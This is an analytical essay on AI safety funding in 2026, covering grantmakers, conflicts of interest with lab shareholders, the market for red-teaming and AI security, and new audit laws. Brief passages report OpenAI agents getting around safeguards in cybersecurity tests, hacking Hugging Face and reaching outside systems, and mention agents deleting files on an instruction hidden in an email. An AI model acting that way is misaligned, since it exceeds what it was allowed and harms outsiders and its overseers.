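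Some of those left without funding turned to the field's other large funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual grantees with their career plans and recorded its support for affected organisations separately. This support helped, but it left people more dependent on Open Philanthropy than before. Having two funders makes a founder safer only if the organisation could survive losing either one.

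### Do funders ask for plans too early?

Podar's complaint that funders expect detailed impact plans too early is plausible. A plan for an organisation that doesn't exist yet is largely guesswork, and people who already know a funder's views will find it easier to write a convincing one. But Podar gave no examples, and nobody seems to have compared what funders ask for.

Funders have good reasons to ask for a plan, however. A group can't tell from market feedback whether it is helping to prevent a catastrophe, so the funder has to judge whether the group's reasoning makes sense. The funder may also see from the plan that the project would do harm.

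Funders also need a way to choose between applicants. Manifund's new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them, about 6%.

The Future Fund tried to make applying much easier. Its open call in early 2022 had a short form and gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did, and the fund supported 69 of them, about 4%. Its staff thought the open call went somewhat worse than expected, but still well enough to justify the time and money. One reader suggested that three weeks was too short for people outside the movement to develop a new idea, which would make the open call a weaker test. The fund also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets from which they could recommend grants. It checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically decided within 72 hours. FTX collapsed before anyone could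 tell how well most of the projects had turned out.

Small grants now require fairly little paperwork. Manifund reports that BlueDot's application for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes and that decisions take five days on average. BlueDot's form for starting a new project takes about 45 minutes, and the GTR AI Safety Fund asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. Podar's complaint is therefore much weaker for a first small grant than it may have been in 2023. There is little public evidence either way for larger grants. It seems fair to expect a detailed case from someone asking for several million dollars, but a founder asking for six months' pay should only have to explain what they will try and what result would make them stop.

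### Money from people with shares in the labs

Much of the new money comes from people and institutions with a financial interest in frontier labs. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder in the table, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team responsible for its safety grants. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and many of its employees are also expected to give. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who supply some of the older money, were early investors in Anthropic.

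Donations from people with Anthropic shares are awkward because some of the likely recipients test the labs' models or campaign for laws to restrain them. Early in 2026, a critic on the EA Forum compared this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute would find it harder to say that a drug doesn't work. Even without instructions from donors, a preference for research that Anthropic can use would leave less money for groups that want it to stop training larger models, and founders would notice which kind of organisation grows.

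The same critic gave three replies to this argument. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, so some may pay for work that criticises the company. Governments and foundations with no links to the labs may also give enough to dilute the influence of Anthropic's donors. And donors who support what they believe in aren't necessarily corrupting anyone. But the critic thought that shared friends, information and financial interests would still push most donors in the same direction. If so, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of AI safety non-profits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on the labs should grow more slowly than average.

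The first prediction will be hard to check, because figures like Manifund's show who distributes the money but often not who earned it. There is little evidence yet on whether grantees hold back. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coefficient cited this approvingly when it described Redwood's new grant. But Coefficient is not OpenAI, so the case doesn't show how an evaluator would treat a lab whose shareholders pay the evaluator's salaries.

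The labs have paid for outside evaluation before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, intended partly to support independent evaluations. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed it at first. When Meridian announced that it was closing, the Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over.

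Some funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says none of its donors dominates. But it doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so a founder can't simply apply there instead. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that neither profits if the policy work they fund helps those companies. Manifund describes the rule as covering Coefficient's own investments, and doesn't mention shares its donors already hold.

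The founder of an organisation that evaluates labs could refuse all money connected with them, but would have to ask each adviser and pooled fund where its money came from, and might then have too little to operate. It would be more practical to publish the list of donors, limit how much comes from any one of them, and ask for multi-year grants so that a funder who dislikes a finding can't stop paying immediately.

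## If funders have so much more money, why are organisations still missing?

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, and the $160 million for Resolution is its largest AI safety grant so far. It has also become faster. Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million, for example, took 12 days.

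The number of people in the field has grown far more slowly than funding. Manifund's figures imply that total giving will rise by a factor of 3.3 between 2025 and 2026, while estimates from McAleese and Kidd put staff growth at around 25% a year. If both are right, there will be about 2.6 times as much grant money per person in 2026 as in 2025. Some of it will buy computing power, and some will pay for work in later years, because a grant committed in 2026 may last until 2029. So giving can grow this fast without many new organisations appearing.

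Coefficient says that a lack of staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring more grantmakers would give it more staff time, but would ease the shortage of people to work on projects only if those grantmakers could find founders who wouldn't otherwise have come forward.

### How a grant is made

Most grants begin with a proposal from a new applicant or an organisation whose current grant is running out. One grantmaker investigates the proposal, checking whether the plan makes sense and whether the applicants can carry it out, and comparing the project with others that the same money could support. The grantmaker may ask for changes, such as a larger budget or an extra hire, before recommending the grant to colleagues. Coefficient has shortened these investigations and cut some of the steps that follow.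 A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

The funder then has to handle contracts, legal checks and payment. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post about grantmakers pointed out that this work increases with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that grants to individuals or to people abroad require extra work. Ten grants of $100,000 therefore take much more work than one of $1 million.

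In active grantmaking, the funder decides that an organisation should exist and recruits someone to found it, without having received a proposal. The grantmaker first has to learn a part of the field well enough to see what is missing, and may find after some weeks that nothing important is missing. The grantmaker then looks for a founder, who may turn the offer down for a job at a lab. If someone accepts, the grantmaker helps them plan the project, make the first hires and meet useful people.

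Suppose renewing a $20 million grant takes three weeks of a grantmaker's time, and creating an organisation with a first grant of $1.5 million takes 26 weeks. The funder gives out about $6.7 million per week of work on the renewal and about $58,000 per week on the new organisation, which therefore takes more than a hundred times as much staff time per dollar. The gap narrows if the new organisation does well, because its later, larger grants will also be quick renewals. But a funder with too much money and too few staff will find it much easier to enlarge the organisations it already knows.

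### Are there too few grantmakers?

In a May 2026 post advertising jobs on Coefficient's AI teams, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers could find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient hired one fewer person, he said, that money usually sat in an account for another year. His team had closed an open call for proposals to free up time to recruit founders. That may have been the right choice, but it left people with their own ideas one fewer way to apply for funding.

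Marcus Abramovitch tested the claim with rough arithmetic in the comments. He extrapolated McAleese's count to about 1,400 people in 2026 and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers. That gives 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations if the average one has ten staff. The real number should be lower, since many of the 1,400 work for labs, companies or governments and don't need grants.

A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out the people who matter most, those who could work on AI safety with funding. Renewals can also take time because grantmakers advise organisations on strategy and hiring. One grantmaker, for example, had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security, and Heron had started new programmes to address them. Abramovitch accepted that bringing people into the field takes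 longer, but little else. He objected that almost anyone could work on AI safety if paid to, and added that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

Abramovitch's ratio is good evidence that looking after existing organisations doesn't require many more grantmakers. It doesn't measure how long it takes to create an organisation, and Muehlhauser wanted new staff mostly for that work. Dividing Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026 by the same 50 people gives $37 million each, which fits Muehlhauser's estimate for a new recruit. But the $37 million is an average, and the next grantmaker might find much weaker projects than the first 50 did.

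Another commenter thought that AI safety had fewer grantmakers per specialist than fields such as space technology, where funders must evaluate 75-page applications that require specialist knowledge. The commenter also asked whether AI safety funders used part-time outside reviewers, as funders elsewhere do. Outside reviewers might speed up decisions, though it would be harder to find AI specialists who are independent of the applicants.

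### Why do known organisations still need money?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), said he could immediately name five organisations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF takes on people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

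Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It wants money from several funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's other options.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient can't reassess every organisation every few months.
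- It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or expansion.

More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reassessments, but they wouldn't make a project better than the alternatives or give an organisation a funder other than Coefficient. Muehlhauser didn't say how many organisations each reason applied to, so it's unclear how much of the underfunding comes from a lack of staff. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

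One reader suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. This seems easy and useful, since SFF could then fund a project that was only stuck in the queue without worrying that Coefficient had found something wrong with it.

Muehlhauser also answered that SFF responds almost entirely to applications, whereas his new recruits would probably spend most of their time on strategy and founding new organisations. The distinction is fair, because another $10 million for METR would be welcome but wouldn't produce an organisation that nobody has started.

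### Who is good enough to choose grants?

Alexander had also asked why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. Muehlhauser said they did. Four people on his team had joined straight from university, or during or soon after graduate school, and all had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. A reader later remarked that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Coefficient can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. Research organisations have the same problem with junior researchers.

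Coefficient had extended the deadline for these jobs because too few people had applied. In June, a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications. That number doesn't prove the applicant's claim that the shortage was imaginary, because most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable, and even a large pool of applicants can contain few people who know AI safety well. But it does show that Coefficient's standards are part of the explanation. Muehlhauser confirmed that the teams often leave posts empty when too few candidates meet a high standard.

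Whether the hiring bar is too high depends on how much damage a weaker grantmaker would do. If each unfilled post leaves $30 million unspent for a year, hiring someone whose grants are two-thirds as good would still be worthwhile, as long as the bad grants only waste money. The case is weaker if some of them do harm. One commenter thought that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI, made years earlier, looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The commenter saw this as a reason to choose grants carefully, but not as a reason for one funder to hire more of the talent.

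Peter Slattery, another commenter, proposed letting more people begin with very small grants or part-time work, and giving larger budgets to those who chose well. This would give funders better evidence than a job application would, but someone experienced would still have to judge the results, and it can take years to tell whether a research grant was a good one.

### Would it help to investigate less?

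Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring, since its grantmakers seemed to spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views about each one. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, answered in June that funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year before, though he called this a subjective impression. Coefficient's shorter investigations suggest he was right.

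Investigating less makes most sense for small grants and for renewals for organisations with a long record. In the example above, a grantmaker who halved the time spent on each of ten renewals would save 15 weeks, a little over half the time one new organisation takes. The proposal would therefore help, and it costs less than hiring, but it can't produce applications for projects that nobody has suggested.

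Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought the argument for more grantmakers depended on whether active grantmaking works. A funder clearly needs people to choose between applicants when strong ones are plentiful and money is short. But Scher thought that in 2026 money was plentiful and strong applicants were few, which left grantmakers with less to do unless they could create applicants. He expected this to be very hard, like most attempts to build up a field, and wanted to see much more evidence before joining a funder himself. He wondered whether ordinary training and recruitment programmes would be a better use of the money.

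Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with recruiting founders, much of it outside his team's network, but gave no figures. Another commenter offered a few possible examples, including the research group Forethought, but still called the overall picture confused. Scher's question remains open. Coefficient could do much to answer it by publishing how many searches it has begun, how many found a founder, and how many of the resulting organisations were doing useful work two years later. Muehlhauser conceded that founders are scarce too, but thought that more time spent searching would turn up more of them. That seems likely at first, when nobody has asked the obvious candidates, but finding them should get harder as the search goes on.

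### Forecasts of new money

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who runs a public goods programme at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read essay on how much charitable money the AI boom might create. She estimated $370 billion in philanthropic assets and potential spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026). That spending would add 6% to 16% to the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Her figures cover every cause, from global health to animal welfare, so AI safety would get only part of the money.

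PierreChuzeville, an EA Forum user, built a model to estimate that part. It includes only two sources of new money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. For each source, the model takes the total value, estimates how much the owners can turn into cash by a given year, and applies assumptions about how fast they give it away and what share goes to AI safety, strictly defined. The resulting estimate is $410 million in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. It jumps in 2028 because PierreChuzeville assumes both sources become much easier to sell that year.

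In the model, the Anthropic founders give more to AI safety each year than the OpenAI Foundation does ($3.68 billion compared with $3.17 billion), even though their pool is smaller ($78.3 billion compared with $221.5 billion). These gifts are about 4.7% of the founders' pool and 1.4% of the foundation's. A small change in these assumed rates would change the total by billions of dollars.

A separate part of the model estimates how much the field could use responsibly, given the supply of talent. In 2028 that is only $920 million, or 13% of the $6.84 billion available. The field can't use the full amount until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has had to be held back or spent on building the field's capacity. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and invites people to challenge the assumptions.

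The model's starting point is the easiest part to challenge. Its figure for AI safety funding in 2025 is $220 million, but Coefficient alone reports $351 million and Manifund's list adds up to $566 million. A strict definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference. But the model's $920 million for 2028 is less than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Either Coefficient is already giving more than the field can use well, or the model's estimate of capacity is too low.

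Correcting the baseline wouldn't remove the gap. In the model, capacity grows to 4.2 times its 2025 level by 2028. Applying the same multiple to Manifund's figure gives $2.4 billion, still far below the $6.84 billion, which excludes money from Coefficient and the other existing funders.

The model's figures for later years may be too optimistic. To use $6.84 billion by 2033, the field's capacity would have to grow by about 49% a year from 2028. If it grew at 25%, like the number of staff, it would reach that level in 2037. Capacity could grow faster than staff numbers, because higher salaries and more computing would let each person use more money, but paying people more doesn't by itself create new organisations.

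### What has arrived so far

Stan (2026) wrote in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that about $40 billion a year depended on two initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed publicly for its IPO in late October, according to International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, and began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gives its valuation as $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has postponed its IPO, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

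Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, and that portion is worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. This is 43% more than the founders' pool in PierreChuzeville's model, and would raise the model's yearly total for AI safety from $6.84 billion to about $8.4 billion if its other assumptions stayed the same. Even if OpenAI's delay meant that its foundation contributed nothing in 2028, the model's original $3.68 billion from the founders would be four times its estimate of what the field could use.

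But a pledge has no fixed date, and the value of the shares may fall. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund, which the model leaves out. It isn't yet clear how much of the pledges or the fund will go to AI safety. The Associated Press found charities for the global poor and for wild animals hoping for a share, and one co-founder is set to give to a savings programme for American children.

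The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but it set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to give at least $1 billion within a year.

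It seems to be on schedule. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short Chinese news item of 4 December, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The item cites the tax filing for these figures, but the filing covers only 2025, so they must have come from another source.

Little of this is visibly AI safety money. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). It has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities improve public services with AI. The OpenAI Foundation does have an AI Resilience programme, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September. But the programme also covers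 the safety of young users and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, so not all of its budget is available to founders of AI safety organisations.

New funders also need grantmakers. Jacob Trefethen, the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, was previously a managing director at Coefficient, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). He works on health, so his move is weak evidence about AI safety grants. But if new foundations recruit mainly from old ones, they will add money faster than they add people able to give it away.

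### Do large grants help newcomers?

Coefficient's latest renewals let established organisations grow quickly. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Redwood Research will have more than $35 million a year from Coefficient for two years. If Redwood spent half of this on computing and the rest on people who cost $350,000 each in salary and overheads, it could employ 50 people, as many as ten organisations of five.

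Some of those 50 might otherwise have founded an organisation or joined a young one. A new organisation with a grant for six to twelve months can't match two years of secure pay, and it has fewer experienced colleagues. If the number of capable senior people is roughly fixed for the next year or two, large grants will mostly raise their salaries and move them to the organisations with the most money.

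The grants could also help new organisations. If Redwood hires from frontier labs or other industries, the field gains people. Established organisations can train junior staff who later start their own, and new organisations can use Epoch's public data for free. These benefits take longer to arrive than the competition for staff, so large grants probably make hiring harder for a new organisation now and easier in a few years.

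There is no direct evidence for either effect. It would help to know where the organisations with the largest grants found their new staff, and whether those people had turned down offers from younger groups. Coefficient could meanwhile reduce the disadvantage by giving more new organisations two or three years of funding from the start. The $160 million for Resolution shows that it is willing to fund a new organisation on a very large scale, but few founders have as much experience as Geoffrey Irving, who leads it.

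## Who will pay for AI safety work?

A founder who can't get a grant, or doesn't want to depend on one, can try to sell something instead. Apart, a research organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, listed possible buyers in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an EA Forum post from about 2024. It expected that companies offering access to their models would want to catch malicious users, that businesses deploying AI would want to protect their data, and that new laws would create work for auditors. All of these customers now exist, but the number of possible buyers ranges from fewer than ten to thousands, depending on the kind of safety work.

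### Other safety organisations

The customers a new founder knows best are usually other people in the field. They need software for running and recording experiments, computing power, and help with recruitment and accounts. A group of five can decide on a purchase in an afternoon if its current grant can cover it.

A company that sells tools to people who work on AI safety has few potential customers. McAleese counted about 1,100 such people in 2025. Nobody seems to have surveyed what they spend on tools, but if each spent an illustrative $5,000 a year, the whole market would be worth $5.5 million a year. A company that won a fifth of it would have annual revenue of $1.1 million, enough to employ five people at $200,000 each in salary and overheads, with $100,000 left for everything else.

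Even this estimate may be too high, because many of the 1,100 work at frontier labs, which can build their own tools. At $5,000 each, the roughly 650 people outside the big institutions would spend $3.25 million, and the company's fifth would be $650,000. But $5,000 may be too low. If each of the 1,100 spent $50,000, the company's fifth would be $11 million. Most of that spending would probably go to computing, though, and a start-up can't easily compete with the large companies that rent it out.

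Safety non-profits have more to spend than when Podar complained about their tight budgets, but a company that sells to them depends on the same few funders. If Coefficient Giving cut its spending, many of the company's customers would cut theirs at about the same time. A funder that wants everyone to have a tool can also pay a non-profit to build it and give it away, and the company then has to compete with a free product.

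### Frontier labs

Labs have far more money. They pay outsiders to red-team a model before its release, which means attacking it to find out what it can be tricked into doing. They also buy evaluations of dangerous abilities, as well as simulated tasks for training.

Gray Swan (2026), a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, says that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to describe how it behaves and how the lab tested it. Being cited in one is good advertising, but not every seller is. Alice, an Israeli company that red-teams models, names Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers, but its chief executive wouldn't tell Bloomberg which models it had tested, because that was confidential (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models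 Anthropic and Google ship*). A start-up under similar terms would find it hard to show its best work to the next customer.

There are perhaps ten labs worth selling to, which gives each one a lot of power over its suppliers. Suppose a start-up has five labs as customers, each paying $1 million a year, and costs of $4.5 million. If one lab leaves, the company goes from a profit of $500,000 to a loss of $500,000. So when that lab asks for a 10% discount, the company will probably agree, because losing $100,000 is better than losing $1 million. If the other four labs get the same discount, the company makes no profit. A company with 500 customers paying $10,000 each has the same revenue but can lose any one of them without much harm.

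The lab can also build the product itself. If three engineers could do it in a year at $1 million each, the lab has little reason to pay an outside supplier more than $3 million, however much the product is worth to it. Its engineers know the model better than any outsider and can work with versions that nobody else has seen. If a supplier proves that its tool is essential, the lab therefore has a good reason to build its own version so that it no longer depends on the supplier.

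Evaluators are safer from this kind of competition, because a lab can't produce an independent opinion of its own models. Their problem is that the lab is paying for the opinion. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and writes a favourable report. The report may be accurate, but customers could take it as approval of the whole system when the main risks were outside the scope. The report would deserve even less trust if the evaluator had helped design the safeguards it was testing.

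Desai wants evaluators to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, work to defined criteria and submit to an independent quality review. She runs an assurance firm that already sells accredited assessments, so strict entry requirements would probably help her business. Her suggestions are still sensible, but a small evaluator may find them expensive. Desai partly recognises this when she warns against making the process too costly for smaller AI developers.

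Banning payment by results solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the lab to hire it again next year. If one lab provides 40% of the evaluator's income, a harsh report could lose it that contract and force it to lay off 40% of its staff. Grants from funders with no ties to the lab would reduce that pressure, but the evaluator would then have to look for grants again.

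### Ordinary businesses

Businesses that use AI are by far the most numerous customers, and they mostly buy AI security. For example, they want to stop a chatbot from leaking customer records, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) from deleting files because of an instruction hidden in an email.

A company has a financial reason to buy safety software if it prevents losses greater than its price. Suppose a retailer thinks its chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing a leak that would cost $2 million in fines, repairs and lost customers. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Software that halves the risk saves $50,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $40,000 a year. Before buying, the retailer can test the software by having a team attack the chatbot with and without it and counting how many attacks succeed.

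Three companies have raised large sums in 2026 to sell this kind of protection. WitnessAI, which monitors and controls how a company's staff and agents use AI, raised $58 million early in the year. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May to sell automated attacks that test AI systems, and software that blocks dangerous behaviour while a system is running. Alice raised $140 million in August, which took its total funding to $280 million.

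Sales figures are much weaker than investment figures. Gray Swan claims over 20 customers, including labs, so its investors put in up to $2 million per existing customer. They are clearly paying for future growth. Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* repeats WitnessAI's claim that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew by more than 500% in twelve months. The company didn't give the starting figure, so revenue could have grown from $200,000 to $1.2 million or from $5 million to $30 million.

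Even Alice's value is uncertain. Dina reports that its chief executive told Bloomberg the round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while one Israeli newspaper put it at $700 million to $800 million. Alice also spent eight years, mostly under the name ActiveFence, cataloguing the worst material on the internet. That archive, which it now uses to test AI models, is an advantage a new founder can't copy quickly.

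The three rounds add up to $238 million, about 13% of the grant money that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. They show that investors believe businesses will pay for AI security, but a large market also attracts large competitors. SentinelOne, a publicly traded cybersecurity company, reportedly invested in Alice and sells to the same buyers. A start-up can get more customers by building its product into a bigger company's platform, as Gray Swan has done with the data company Snowflake. But Gray Swan could lose access to those customers if Snowflake later offers its own version.

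Businesses were already buying some safety work, such as reliability, security and monitoring, before anyone thought of it as a market for AI safety. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* contrasted $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader pointed out that the larger figure must include a lot of this work, and Apart agreed completely. The gap between the two figures is therefore a poor guide to unmet demand.

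### Why severe harm has so few buyers

A company that sells chatbot security may do little about the disasters its founder entered the field to prevent. Protection against those disasters is harder to sell, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

Suppose an AI developer worth $2 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the owners can't lose more than the $2 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is only $2 million a year. A safety product that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be well worth buying from society's point of view, but it would cost the developer more than it saved the owners.

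A lab as large as Anthropic, by contrast, which was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing, could pay for $100 billion of damage, and would have a strong reason to prevent it if it expected the courts to make it pay. It may not expect that, because the victims would have to prove that its model caused the harm and that the lab was at fault. No company could compensate anyone for the worst outcome that people in AI safety worry about, which is humans losing control of AI altogether.

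The other difficulty is that disasters on this scale haven't happened yet. A retailer can count the attacks that its security software blocked last week. A lab that buys protection against a model escaping its control may see nothing happen for five years, whether the product works, doesn't work or guards against something that was never going to happen. Without past cases, the seller can't show how likely the harm is or how much the product reduces the risk, so a buyer with other urgent problems will be tempted to wait.

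Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety can be a profitable business. He is a former president of Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, and founded the Safe AI Fund, a venture fund for such companies. Yet he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some of the most serious risks, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and says these need public investment and international cooperation. His concession is convincing partly because it goes against his interest as an investor.

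A founder selling better containment for AI agents can now point to real cases. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems, incidents it called a "warning shot" (MLex, 2026). But outsiders suffered much of the damage, so a lab's willingness to pay still depends on its reputation, its sense of responsibility and the law.

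### Governments

Governments are natural buyers of AI safety work because the public would bear most of the harm from unsafe AI. They could pay for evaluations of new models, research that no company will fund, and advice on writing rules. But few governments have a body that tests frontier models, and such a body may prefer to employ its own researchers, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Geoffrey Irving.

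Governments are also slow to buy. If a start-up spends $100,000 a month and a government contract arrives nine months late, the start-up needs another $900,000 to survive the delay. A new government may lose interest in the work, or decide to do it differently. In the United States, the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for examining frontier models before their release, but critics have faulted the administration for keeping the details private. Founders can't design products for the scheme without knowing its requirements.

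American states may offer smaller opportunities. MLex mentions working groups and pilot programmes on AI auditing in Virginia and Connecticut. These could give a new evaluator an early reference, but they aren't yet a market.

### Laws that create customers

A government can also create demand without buying anything, by making companies pay for outside checks. Only one of the laws below requires anyone to hire an auditor, though several recent measures seem to.

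| Measure | Whom it covers | Must anyone hire an outside auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Auditors who want the state to recognise their expertise | No |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | People who sell certain AI audits | No, but sellers must register from 2029 |
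| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | No, developers can test their own models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | Not by law, but all six have agreed to |

The Illinois law is the most useful to a founder. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its audit rule covers developers that earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer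 chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require it to change auditors after a few years.

The audit only checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, above all whether it follows the safety framework it wrote itself. An auditor could find that a developer has kept all its promises even if those promises are too weak to make its models safe. This work is closer to accounting than to AI safety research. Researchers may benefit more from a different part of the law, which requires the largest developers to publish how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, even if they weren't involved at all.

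Accountants have also noticed the market for AI audits. When the Illinois House passed the bill, its sponsor Daniel Didech said that both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. An accounting firm that lacks the technical knowledge can contract with people who have it, so a start-up might do better supplying an accounting firm than competing with one.

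There won't be much audit work at first. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects the thresholds to cover only a handful of developers today. If ten developers each paid an illustrative $3 million a year for an audit, the market would be $30 million a year. If accounting firms took two-thirds of it, the remaining $10 million would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each. This would be plenty for one or two start-ups, but not for dozens.

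Congress could change the rules before the first audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require audits nationally and override state laws on the subject, but it hasn't advanced. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules require equivalent independent audits. Auditors would keep their customers in either case, but they would lose them if a federal law overrode the states without requiring audits.

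California has so far concentrated on the sellers of audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's frontier AI law, like New York's, doesn't require independent audits. A separate law, SB 813, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as experts in AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law explicitly says that nobody has to hire one, and a press release from the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one reason under the law to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court can take into account an audit that followed the law's standards, though the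 audit doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 adds costs for auditors. From 2029, they must register with the state before offering or conducting the audits the bill covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must also pay an annual fee and follow rules on independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements because their profession already has a regulator. The exemption is reasonable, but it gives accounting firms another advantage over start-ups.

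In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce serious risks. Developers may do this themselves, but those that sign the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a suitable one. The code gives evaluators a better chance of paid work than the Act alone, although that exception may matter a great deal in such a small field.

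The White House accord could produce customers soonest. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that it is one page long and entirely voluntary. The companies involved are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. On 3 December they agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January.

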